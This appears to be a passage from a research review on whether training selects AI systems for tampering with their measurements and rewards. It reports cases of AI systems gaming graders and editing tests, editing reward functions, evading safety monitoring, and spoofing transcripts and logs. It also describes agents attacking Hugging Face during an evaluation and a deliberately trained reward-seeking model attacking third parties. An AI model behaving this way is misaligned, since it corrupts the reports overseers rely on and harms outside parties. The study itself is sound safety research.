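Training can favor one of these systems over another only when they earn different rewards. While the camera is accurate and the systems can't tamper with it, they earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on their starting shares and on inductive bias. Geodesic illustrates this with a mixture of three "cognitive patterns". One usually fails, one is aligned, and one is misaligned but acts exactly like the aligned pattern during training. Runs that began with different shares of the aligned and misaligned patterns looked identical throughout training,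 but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern did well in new situations.

Once systems can earn reward by covering the camera, the one that wants the diamond safe earns less than those that do so. The other three can all learn to cover the lens, so training still does not distinguish among them. To tell them apart, overseers would need cases where the reward does not match the picture. For example, they could sometimes compute the reward from a hidden scale under the pedestal. The system that wants a picture would keep covering the lens and lose reward, while one that wanted reward and worked out how it was being computed would stop.

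If overseers catch and penalize every attempt, they weaken the habit of covering and the desire for a good picture. But a system that wants reward stops covering as soon as it expects the penalty, and from then on it gets as much reward as the system that wants the diamond safe. Højmark and colleagues warn that this kind of training may change only what a model believes its grader rewards, and leave its underlying preferences unchanged.

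### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 as a general way to compare motives. Mallen explained it further in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model is about which cognitive patterns, the processes inside a network that drive its actions, cause actions that lead training to keep those patterns.

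The answer comes from the model's causal graph, which shows what an action can lead to. In a simple version for the vault, the system's action keeps the diamond in place, so the picture looks good and the reward is high. Training therefore strengthens the pattern behind the action, and that pattern influences the system after release. That influence can lead to further results, such as money or power. In the model, a motive is fit if the behavior it causes gives the motive a lot of influence after release.

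Three kinds of motive can be about as fit as possible. *Fitness-seekers* want that influence itself, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* want something later in the chain, such as long-term power, and try to do well in training to get it. *Kludges* are collections of aims from earlier in the chain that happen to suit the training tasks, such as hardcoding test answers and flattering users.

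The motives in all three families lead to the same behavior in training, including tampering wherever tampering earns more reward. The reward-directed vault system is a fitness-seeker, and the bundle of habits is a kludge. A system that simply wants the diamond safe belongs to none of these families, because it loses reward whenever the measurements are wrong. Developers can reduce this disadvantage, for instance by telling a model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed, so that one that wants to follow instructions will exploit them too.

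The ranking is therefore more informative about behavior than about motives. If training favors tampering, the model predicts tampering, but it does not predict which of the three families will produce it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also concedes that the model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own aims, which Mallen thinks may turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. He compares this with people, whose motives depend a great deal on culture as well as on selection among their ancestors.

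### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's January 2026 post *Fitness-Seekers*, which describes this family, also compares it with scheming. A schemer's goal applies across training tasks, as a fitness-seeker's does, but the schemer must also keep reasoning that doing well in training serves its long-term purpose. This reasoning never changes what it does in training, so it might disappear and leave a system that just wants to do well.

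The post distinguishes three main types of fitness-seeker. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the whole attempt at a task. A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the reward that training will credit to its current action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number that usually makes later rewards count for less. Language models typically get a single reward at the end, which training credits to every action, so the two types then behave identically. A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the system doing the work after release, and will give up reward for this if necessary.

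These types treat tampering differently. If a reward-on-the-episode seeker found a bug that let it overwrite the number used to update it, it would do so even if the tests failed and the recorded score was low. Developers could look for such a system with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer it full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. In theory, it would set its reward to the maximum, even knowing that the developers might then not release it. A deployment influence seeker would decline, to avoid being discovered. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and Redwood Research thinks it may well not.

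The post's definition of fitness-seeking excludes rote tricks, such as hardcoding answers to faulty tests. It suggests that systems with only such habits are probably less dangerous, because they have less ambition and may act coherently only in familiar conditions. A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

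One commenter doubted that a general goal helps much in training. A system that wants to do well on tests still has to learn almost everything about how to pass any particular one. If that is as hard to learn with the goal as without it, then it is unclear why training would favor the goal over a set of habits.

### A toy model of when reward-seeking wins

*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post whose full title promises "toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking", turns this doubt into a question about rates of learning. It calls an attempt at a task reward-seeking if the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. In one training environment, the average reward is:

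R = p × s + (1 − p) × h

Here p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill, s, is the average reward of such attempts. The local skill, h, is the average reward of all other attempts, which rely on habits suited to one environment. The skill gap is positive if s is greater than h.

Each of these three quantities depends on one adjustable number through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In a single environment, following the gradient of R changes the three numbers at these speeds:

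- for p: p(1 − p)(s − h)
- for s: a × p × s(1 − s)
- for h: b × (1 − p) × h(1 − h)

The constants a and b, which the post calls learnabilities, set how quickly each skill improves with practice. Reward-seeking spreads only while it produces more reward than the habits do. But the habits also improve, and both skills have the same maximum, so the gap between them can close before reward-seeking becomes common.

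Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, with s = 0.6, h = 0.3 and both learnabilities equal to 1. The number behind p rises at about 0.003 and the number behind h at about 0.208, or 70 times as fast, so the habits will probably catch up while reward-seeking is still rare. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more skilled and the habits improve slowly, or if it starts with no advantage but its own skill improves fast enough.

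Training in more environments can favor a tendency to reason about reward over local habits, because what a model learns in one environment can carry over to others. Suppose the tendency transfers fully between environments and habits do not transfer at all. With 70 environments like the one above, the tendency would at first rise as fast as the local skill. If only 0.1% of attempts were reward-seeking at first, matching that rate would take 700 environments.

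This comparison of starting speeds is cruder than the post's calculation, which follows training to the end, but the pattern is similar. *Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. Critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. The pattern also held in simulations where transfer between environments weakened as they became less alike. Those simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the habits.

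If these assumptions hold, broad training can turn a rare way of thinking into the usual one, and Turner's prediction becomes less reliable as developers add environments. But nobody has yet measured the quantities in a real training run. The post proposes training small test cases with known skill gaps to see whether the equations fit. It also acknowledges some unrealistic simplifications, such as treating every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assuming that practice at one skill never improves the other.

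A commenter also objected that the model does not account for the resources that skills require. If reasoning about reward helps only a system that already has the local skill, improving that skill might work better than adding the extra reasoning. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments but is not a form of reward-seeking, so a habit of thought can spread widely without having anything to do with graders.

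The model does not predict how often a system will tamper. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that a reward-seeker may behave well, for example if it asks itself what a good grader would reward. An attempt that counts as not reward-seeking could still be tampering, such as covering a camera out of habit.

### "Weak" and "true" reward optimization

In an online discussion of Turner's argument, one commenter questioned whether it matters in practice if a system "truly" optimizes reward. A true reward optimizer would bypass the task and set the reward directly if it could. A "weak" one does whatever would make the unmodified reward function return a higher value. The commenter thought the two would behave differently only in rare situations where the system could overwrite the stored reward. After release there may be no stored reward, and a true reward optimizer might then become obviously confused,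 which could even be helpful.

Others replied that the difference would change what developers should do. Developers who knew that a system wanted reward itself could worry less about whether it had learned some unrelated goal and more about protecting the reward process from interference. Those replying added that future systems may keep learning after release, in which case there would still be a reward to seize. The commenter accepted this point, but doubted that a system would come to want the stored number unless it had found a way to change that number during training, which a well-built training setup would make very difficult. Another participant thought wanting literal reward was quite plausible, and compared it with drug addiction in people.

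Weak optimization can be just as harmful. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, one reader imagined an assistant rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If it planned carefully, it might force the user to exercise forever and stop anyone from switching it off, all without touching the reward function. The reader's point was that whether a system plans ahead is a separate question from whether it treats the reward process as something it can change.

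The distinction between weak and true reward optimizers matters less for measurement tampering than either side of the dispute suggests. Covering a camera does not change the reward function, so a weak reward optimizer would do it, and so would a true one that had no easier way to get reward. Only the true optimizer would have a reason to attack the computer that stores the score.

### How far tampering spreads

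Turner's argument matters because the motive behind tampering affects where else it will appear. Suppose a model has learned to skip difficult tests and a company then puts it in charge of a warehouse with security cameras. If skipping tests is only a habit, it gives the model no reason to tamper with the cameras. If the model skips tests because it wants reward or good readings, it has a reason to look for a way to fool the cameras too. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this argument about current models that exploit their tests. A competent reward-seeker would look for new methods as they became available, whereas a kludge fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue strategies it has never tried.

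This weakens the premise that tampering will persist as systems improve. If tampering is only a collection of habits, a system learns each kind only by stumbling on it, or on something close to it, and being rewarded. Developers are unlikely to reward a system in training for hiding a real catastrophe, so the worry that it will hide one depends on the system having either habits or a motive that generalizes very widely.

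But the desire for a picture of a diamond also generalizes widely, since a system that has it would look for ways to fake pictures in any building with cameras. Turner's argument does less to rule out this system. The network in his maze never has to represent its reward, while a vault system receives camera images at every step and has to process them to do its job, so training has much more from which to form a motive about images. The images also keep coming after release, when there may no longer be any reward to pursue.

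Developers cannot easily tell which motive they have produced, as the late o3 checkpoint's tangled reasoning in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* illustrates. Watching a model rewrite familiar tests reveals even less, because a habit and a general aim would both produce that behavior. A better test would give the model a way to fake a kind of measurement that was absent from its training.

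## What have models done when tampering was possible?

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that left more and more room for gaming. They then gave the models a task from outside that series, in which a model could rewrite the code that computed its own reward.

The models occasionally tampered. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate below 1%. Turner, who counts the result in favor of his view, cites 8 cases in about 33,000 trials, or roughly one in 4,000.

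Nobody had rewarded the models for editing their reward function, so the rate measures generalization, meaning how often a habit of gaming earlier tasks carries over to a more serious kind of interference. It does not measure selection, which requires the behavior to earn reward during training. If the researchers had then trained the models on the final task and let the edited rewards count, 33,000 attempts at Turner's rate would have included about eight edits, and training would have strengthened each of them. With so few edits, the outcome could easily have depended on chance, as it did in some of Geodesic's simulations.

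Denison and colleagues also tried to remove the behavior by retraining the models on behavior that did not game the tasks, and by using harmlessness training, which teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Neither eliminated the reward editing, but a partial reduction would be hard to detect at such a low rate. If the true rate produces eight cases on average, about one in ten batches of trials will contain four or fewer by chance. The corrections were incomplete, but they may have had some effect.

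Uuk and colleagues consider the curriculum artificial because ordinary training may never lead a model through such a sequence. Editing the reward function is also more drastic than corrupting a measurement, so a low rate of reward editing does not imply a low rate of measurement corruption.

### Training that rewarded interference with tests

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training it uses for its commercial models. Interfering with tests could earn reward during this training, so the training could reinforce it. The researchers first told the models that such cheating was possible, either in the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents (invented texts about the subject). The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded.

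The researchers largely satisfied the exploration premise themselves by making the models aware of cheating. Their study is informative about how training affects tampering that a model already tries, but much less informative about how often a model would think of tampering unaided.

The documents can also change behavior on their own. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude, the company's model, tends to hack rewards. This training could make a model hack more or less often, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of hacking.

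*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication of the production study in a simpler environment that anyone can use. The researchers did four or five training runs for each setting and then tested the final models for misalignment. When the models learned about the hacks from the prompt, being rewarded for hacking made them more misaligned. The increase was smaller when the training prompt told the model that the hack was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation. Training on environments that resisted hacking also helped.

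The replication also included models trained on synthetic documents. Rewarding hacking made these models more misaligned too, and inoculation in the prompt still worked. The documents themselves did not inoculate the models, though the researchers had hoped they would and behavioral tests suggested that the models had absorbed the intended belief. Training on the documents also raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, mainly on a test of whether a model would disrupt a monitor. Some of the misbehavior in experiments of this design may therefore come from the document training rather than the reward.

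### Do models find tampering unprompted?

Other researchers have left out the preparation. In *Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming puzzles. The model could also overwrite the function meant to test its solutions. Nobody told it to do this or trained it on examples, but it learned to within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run the researchers observed. Afterwards, it overwrote the function 79% of the time in the evaluation environment.

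This is direct evidence that training selected for tampering. The model was able to tamper, it tried tampering, tampering earned more reward, and nobody intervened, so the first four premises of the worry held. But the researchers had built the environment to produce this result, and real training environments may have fewer or less obvious opportunities to tamper.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives a reason to doubt that training will select for tampering. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, built a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty checker, and a separate secure checker shows whether a program works. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. After further training on some of the exploits, they got better at exploits they had not seen, but only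 when asked to hack. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models improved on unseen exploits whether or not they were asked to hack.

Both projects used Qwen models, so the difference probably comes partly from the environments. Overwriting one visible function works on every puzzle. With many kinds of exploit, a model may need a different one for each checker, and practice with one may help little with the next. This explanation is a guess, because the two projects also differed in other ways. If it is right, how fast training selects for tampering depends heavily on how easily a model stumbles on a method that works on every task.

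Training can also select strongly for tampering that rarely appears under a different prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to write an arithmetic expression in one file, but it can also change the file containing the test that checks the expression. The researchers trained two Qwen models with an extra sentence in the prompt that drew attention to passing the test. During training, both models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the exploitation almost disappeared. Anyone who had tested only the finished models, without that sentence, might have concluded that training did not favor tampering.

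### A reset button in a grid world

An experiment with much simpler agents found a low rate of a different kind of tampering. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained small networks from scratch in DoorKey, a grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward, but an untrained agent rarely gets there, so Metoyer added a second reward to guide it.

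The second reward works like the relief of hunger. The agent has four needs, one each for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. Each need h starts at 0.5 and falls when the matching event occurs. The total drive V and the reward r are:

V = Σ w × h²

r = V before the step − V after the step

The weights w set how much each need counts. Metoyer chose them and the other settings by trying 120 candidates and keeping one under which agents learned well. At the start V is 0.64, of which the pickup need contributes 0.16 and the toggle need 0.10. Each reward equals a fall in V, so the rewards over an episode add up to V at the start minus V at the end. An agent can therefore collect at most 0.64 from these rewards.

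Metoyer then gave the agents a free action that set all four needs to zero. Using it once at the start gives the full 0.64 immediately. This is tampering with an input to the reward function, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and it earned reward during training. Averaged over all of training, the agents' success rate was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 runs learned the task without the reset, but only 4 did with it. In separate runs, agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286, so a guide the agents could tamper with appears to have been worse than no guide.

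The agents nevertheless pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps in the last tenth of training. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would have pressed it on 14.3%. The agents' rate was above 14.3% early in training and then declined.

This does not mean that training selected against tampering, because presses after the first earn very little. After the first press, three of the four needs stay at zero for the rest of the episode, and the need for new views takes about 258 steps to refill fully. An agent that presses on 7.9% of steps will first press after about 13 steps on average, which is early enough to collect almost all of the reward available from its needs. The agents with the reset earned an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, very close to the maximum.

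Agents with a working reset can also be compared with agents whose reset did nothing, rather than with random choice. When Metoyer disabled the reset, trained agents used that action on 0.004% of late steps. Agents with the working reset used it about 2,000 times as often.

Part of that difference may arise because the agents with the reset hadn't learned a definite policy. Metoyer measured the entropy of the agents' choices, which is 1.946 for a policy that picks actions at random and 0 for one that always makes the same choice in a given situation. Late in training, the entropy was 1.516 with the reset and 0.387 without it. The agents with the reset were still acting fairly randomly, so they would press every button some of the time.

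Judging by the numbers, pressing the reset button seems to remove the rewards that guide the agent to the key and the door. The agent normally earns these rewards for its first pickup and its first toggle. The reset brings the needs behind them to zero, so picking up the key and opening the door no longer earn anything. Even a nearly random agent soon presses the button, collects the reward for doing so and loses the guidance.

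Metoyer's earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), helps separate what the reward favored from what the agents learned. The guiding reward was designed by hand, and agents learned DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with a reset action and 71 of 80 without it. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total, but Metoyer calculated that each of 200 sampled layouts had a route to the goal that earned more. On the best routes Metoyer found, the agent pressed the reset once or twice and then completed the task. Metoyer did this calculation after the experiments and for an agent that can see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. Still, it indicates that abandoning the task was a failure of learning, not the behavior with the highest reward. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, agents learned the task in every run.

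The experiments therefore show that an opportunity to tamper can ruin training without producing a dedicated tamperer. The highest-scoring behavior included both honest work and tampering, so the experiments do not show training replacing honest work with tampering because tampering scores better. The agents also tampered with a reward that guided their learning, while the task reward still accurately measured whether they had reached the goal. *Found by Search* adds the practical warning that the search for the guiding reward could not favor one that resisted the reset, because the reset was absent during the search.

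### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of cybersecurity skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

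According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of the report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in his own summary that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer, the program that grades solutions, to accept cheated ones. He wrote that they tried to tamper with logs as part of this effort.

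METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer was implemented. The agents already had a way to produce false solutions, but they did not know what the scorer would accept. Much of their effort therefore went into understanding and corrupting a measurement, and they attacked another company for that purpose.

An excerpt in the discussion of the report's forum copy shows that one agent identified the activity as malicious and refused to take part. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Because people judge what an agent did from its transcript, a spoofed transcript is itself a corrupted measurement.

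The incident is much more realistic than a grid world, but it provides weaker evidence about selection. The agents were taking a test, and their behavior does not show which earlier rewards, if any, produced it. They may have carried over a habit of exploiting graders from training, or they may have reasoned that they should target the scorer because the task was difficult and they had been strongly instructed to finish it. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced this kind of misbehavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

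Outsiders also have to rely on an inquiry that OpenAI hosted. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum copy objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms of access, and wanted companies to give accident investigators full access and editorial independence.

### A model trained on hackable tasks

Anthropic has tested one possible cause. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus, and they think its training plausibly approximates a real training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

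Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training tasks, and then went much further in simulated tests. In a simulation that reproduced the circumstances of the Hugging Face incident, it attacked systems outside its task to look for the answers and tried to take control of the grader. In another, it attacked a third party's infrastructure after describing that infrastructure as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. While doing these things, it often wrote about satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

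The researchers also ran the attack simulations on the model as it was before this training, and it never carried out an unauthorized attack. The training is therefore a likely cause of the change. The investigators at OpenAI could not establish whether training had caused their agents' behavior. Qi and colleagues conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

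Training rewarded hacking in the 80 environments, so the model's cheating there reflects selection. The simulated attacks are generalization, as in the experiment by Denison and colleagues, but here the model generalized to complicated and harmful sequences of actions. However, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no rewarding way to misbehave. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current attempt. They describe it as a reward-on-the-episode seeker, one of the types in Redwood Research's account of fitness-seeking.

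This pattern is hard to explain as a collection of narrow habits, because the model looked for ways to satisfy graders in situations it had not practiced. It also comes closer than earlier results to what Turner said would refute his prediction. But his test requires a consistent preference for reward over the task, and willingness to tamper in some simulations does not show that.

Anthropic has also had incidents, and it acknowledged in its assessment of them that its pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that give models an incentive to misbehave, which implies that it thinks those environments contribute to the problem.

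### How strong is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues graded the published evidence in a review that appeared in October 2026. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of AI, including reward hacking. Three of the reviewers independently scored each study on three questions:

- **Construct validity:** does the study measure the property it is supposed to measure?
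- **Content validity:** does it cover all the important aspects of that property?
- **External validity:** do the results carry over to real conditions?

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A study with even one "insufficient" score counted as speculative evidence. A study with mostly "proceed with caution" scores counted as weak evidence, for or against the property.

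The reviewers judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence. They stress that it is not an estimate of probability. They based the judgment on only two studies. The first, an experiment by Denison and colleagues, received "caution" from all three reviewers on all three questions. The second, a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, examined specification gaming in reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Two reviewers found the second study's construct validity reasonable and one found it insufficient. Their concerns included questionable prompting, an imprecise definition of the property and too little variation in the prompts.

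The grade depends on how strict the scoring is. When Uuk and colleagues considered how a stricter reviewer might have scored the studies, reward hacking dropped to "speculative", while a more generous reviewer would have left it at "weakly plausible". Across the whole review, all three reviewers agreed on 60% of the scores.

Neither study of reward hacking tests whether training favors tampering. Denison and colleagues measured reward editing but did not reward it, and Bondarenko and colleagues studied gaming under particular prompts. The grade therefore applies to the claim that models sometimes exploit faulty rewards. Uuk and colleagues see the main uncertainty as whether models would do so under natural conditions, without a special curriculum or a suggestive prompt.

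Researchers have few natural cases with which to resolve this. When METR collected transcripts of concerning behavior by AI agents for its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), it warned that the natural examples were few and lacked variety, while the prompted ones might be unrealistic and were often obvious. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to create fully realistic conditions for the most dangerous behaviors.

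The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, so it also leaves out Anthropic's production study, Hacker-Opus and the Hugging Face incident. Hacker-Opus answers part of the objection about artificial training, because its environments came from real production. But Qi and colleagues trained only one model and tested its attacks in simulations. Under the review's scoring guide, reliance on a single model can be a reason to rate external validity "insufficient", so a strict reviewer could still call the result speculative. The Hugging Face incident involved a real attack, but without a comparison like the one Qi and colleagues made, it cannot show what role training played.

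## Is tampering harder to learn than the real task?

The experiments that produced the most tampering also made it easy. In *Steering RL Training*, overwriting a single function was enough to pass every puzzle. Skeptics argue that real measurements are rarely so easy to corrupt, and that doing the task will usually be easier for a system in training than faking the record of it. Honest work would then earn reward sooner and more often, and training would strengthen it. Skeptics need to show only that tampering is usually harder than the task, not that it is impossible, because ARC predicts trouble only if corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal.

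### What a successful forgery requires

Suppose the owner of the diamond installs a camera, a scale under the pedestal, and a detector that measures how the stone reflects a beam of light. A system that keeps the diamond in place needs no information about the sensors, because the diamond's presence produces the right reading on all three. If the system lets a thief take the diamond, it has to identify each sensor, gain access to it, and supply the reading it would give if the diamond were still there. The false readings must also agree with each other. For example, if a guard lifts the supposed diamond to dust the pedestal, the camera image has to show an empty pedestal at the same moment the scale reads zero.

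Tampering can also be harder to learn because partial success may earn no reward. In honest work, a program that passes six tests out of ten may earn 0.6, and a slightly better program earns slightly more, so training can improve it in small steps. Whether training can do the same for tampering depends on the owner's rule. If the owner gives a reward only when all three readings are good, a system that fools the camera but not the scale earns nothing. If the reward is the average of the three readings, fooling the camera alone earns a third of the full reward, and training can teach the forgeries one at a time.

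Attempts to tamper are also likely to be rare. Pretraining text contains far more programs that people wrote to solve a problem than examples of people falsifying test results. A language model therefore starts reinforcement learning with a strong tendency to attempt the task and at most a weak one to tamper with the measurement.

### Honest work against three sensors

Suppose the system has a 30% chance of fooling each of the three sensors, independently of the others. It then fools all three in 2.7% of its attempts (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If it tries to tamper in 1% of episodes (complete attempts at the task), it is rewarded for tampering in about one episode in 3,700.

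In the other 99,000 episodes the system works honestly. If it can do the task 40% of the time, honest work earns 39,600 rewards. By the formula from the first section, the average reward is about 0.396 and the push on tampering is 0.01 × (0.027 − 0.396) = −0.0037, so tampering becomes rarer. But if the sensors are just as hard to fool and the system can do the task only 0.01% of the time, honest work earns about 10 rewards, compared with 27 for tampering. The average reward is then about 0.0004 and the push on tampering is about +0.0003, so tampering spreads.

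The order can reverse well before the task is that difficult. In this simple model, tampering spreads whenever tampering attempts succeed more often than honest ones, and the 1% rate of tampering attempts affects only how fast it spreads. On a task that the system can do 1% of the time, honest work would earn 990 rewards and tampering 27, yet tampering would still spread because its success rate of 2.7% is higher than 1%.

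However, the success rates in the model are fixed. A real network would also get better at the task by learning from 990 rewarded solutions. Its honest success rate might pass 2.7% before it had learned much about sensors from 27 scattered successes. The outcome then depends on how quickly each skill improves, as it did in the *Physics of RL* model of reward-seeking.

Skill at forgery can also improve suddenly. If the chance of fooling each of three sensors rises from 30% to 90%, the chance of fooling all three rises from 2.7% to 73%. A low success rate early in training therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate later.

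An extra requirement can make fakes easier to find than the real thing, as the Fermat test for prime numbers shows. The test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few non-primes called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A search for numbers that always pass will return mostly primes, because Carmichael numbers are scarce. But if the number must also be larger than 3 and divisible by 3, no prime qualifies, and the search returns 561. ARC, which uses the test as an analogy for sensors, notes that a search may return fakes if the extra property is rare among primes and common among other numbers.

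### One log for every sensor

Adding independent sensors looks like a strong defense. The system's chance of fooling all of them falls from 2.7% with three sensors to 0.24% with five and about 0.0006% with ten.

Now suppose all the sensors write their readings to one log, and the program that computes the reward reads only the log. A system that breaks into the log can easily enter readings that agree. If 30% of break-in attempts succeed, tampering earns 300 rewards in 100,000 episodes instead of 27. The success rate is the same with ten sensors as with three, because the system no longer has to fool any of them. Even if the owner protects the log so well that only 5% of attempts succeed, that rate is nearly twice the 2.7% for three independent sensors.

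Sensors that keep separate logs can still share a weakness. Three cameras of the same model may have the same software flaw, so a system that can fool one can probably fool all three. Shared weaknesses are normal in programming. A project may have hundreds of tests, but one program usually runs them all and reports the result, so a system can appear to pass every test by making that program exit early with a success signal.

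ARC considers the extreme case in which AI systems seize control of the world. If a sensor reading is just whatever gets recorded in a data center, those systems could rewrite every reading, however many sensors there were. ARC still considers redundant sensors a possible defense. Developers could study how each kind of sensor might fail, use other AI systems to help build better ones, and treat any avoidable oddity in the readings as a sign of tampering. ARC finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace. But it is also concerned that this defense would leave the most capable systems motivated to tamper, with only the balance of physical power to stop them.

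### Knowledge from earlier training

ARC points out that it is much easier to build sensors that random actions will not corrupt than sensors that a powerful AI cannot corrupt. A policy that produces sensible, coordinated actions is more likely than a random one to do the task, but also more likely to succeed at tampering.

*Countdown-Code* tested the effect of prior knowledge using arithmetic puzzles that a model can also pass by altering the files. It first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. All eight could alter the files, and cheating would have earned the same reward as solving the puzzles, but only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, which is good evidence for the objection.

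The researchers then had the resistant models imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the solutions involved cheating. The models still almost never cheated afterward, but two of them reached cheating rates of 80–90% during the reinforcement learning that followed, even though the arithmetic was no harder and the files no easier to edit. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and changed only the share that involved cheating. Three small models generally began cheating earlier when that share was higher.

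Prior knowledge did not reverse the order for every model. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after imitating the same solutions. The examples also influenced which method a model used. A model that had seen them almost always rewrote the test, while one that had learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone left the test file untouched and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

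### Hard and impossible tasks

The o4-mini model cheated when it could not find a correct solution. Several groups have since deliberately studied such situations, mostly using finished models without further training.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two established programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to classify 7 as not prime. No correct program can pass such a test, so a model that passes must have cheated. The models had instructions not to modify the tests, but they could edit the test files.

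Zhong and colleagues altered tasks from two coding benchmarks so that honest work could not pass. In the versions where they changed a single expected answer, GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, cheated on 76% of tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. It cheated on only 2.9% of the shorter, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. An impossible task is therefore not enough to make a model cheat.

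How often the models cheated depended heavily on the setting. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, although the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. In another version of the SWE-bench tasks, where the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag the task for a human and stop. Much of its cheating therefore happened because no honest response counted as finishing the task. Developers can make honest work competitive with cheating again by rewarding a system in training for reporting that a task is impossible.

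Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. Each of 20 small Python tasks had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the researchers added later as an exploratory case, cheated in all 120.

Few of these cases were tampering, however. The five models that cheated did so in 467 attempts, but they edited the test file in only 27. In the rest, they changed their own program to satisfy the bad test, for example by adding a special case for one input. This is specification gaming, and it doesn't interfere with the measurement. Editing the test file was rare even though it is simple, but that may be because the instructions prohibited it.

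The instructions were also ambiguous. They told the model to follow the specification, but added that the team would accept the task when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti told the models to prioritize the specification and leave a contradictory test failing, none of the seven cheated in 280 attempts. Some of the original cheating may therefore have been a guess about which instruction mattered more, although the models nearly always recognized the conflict in their reasoning.

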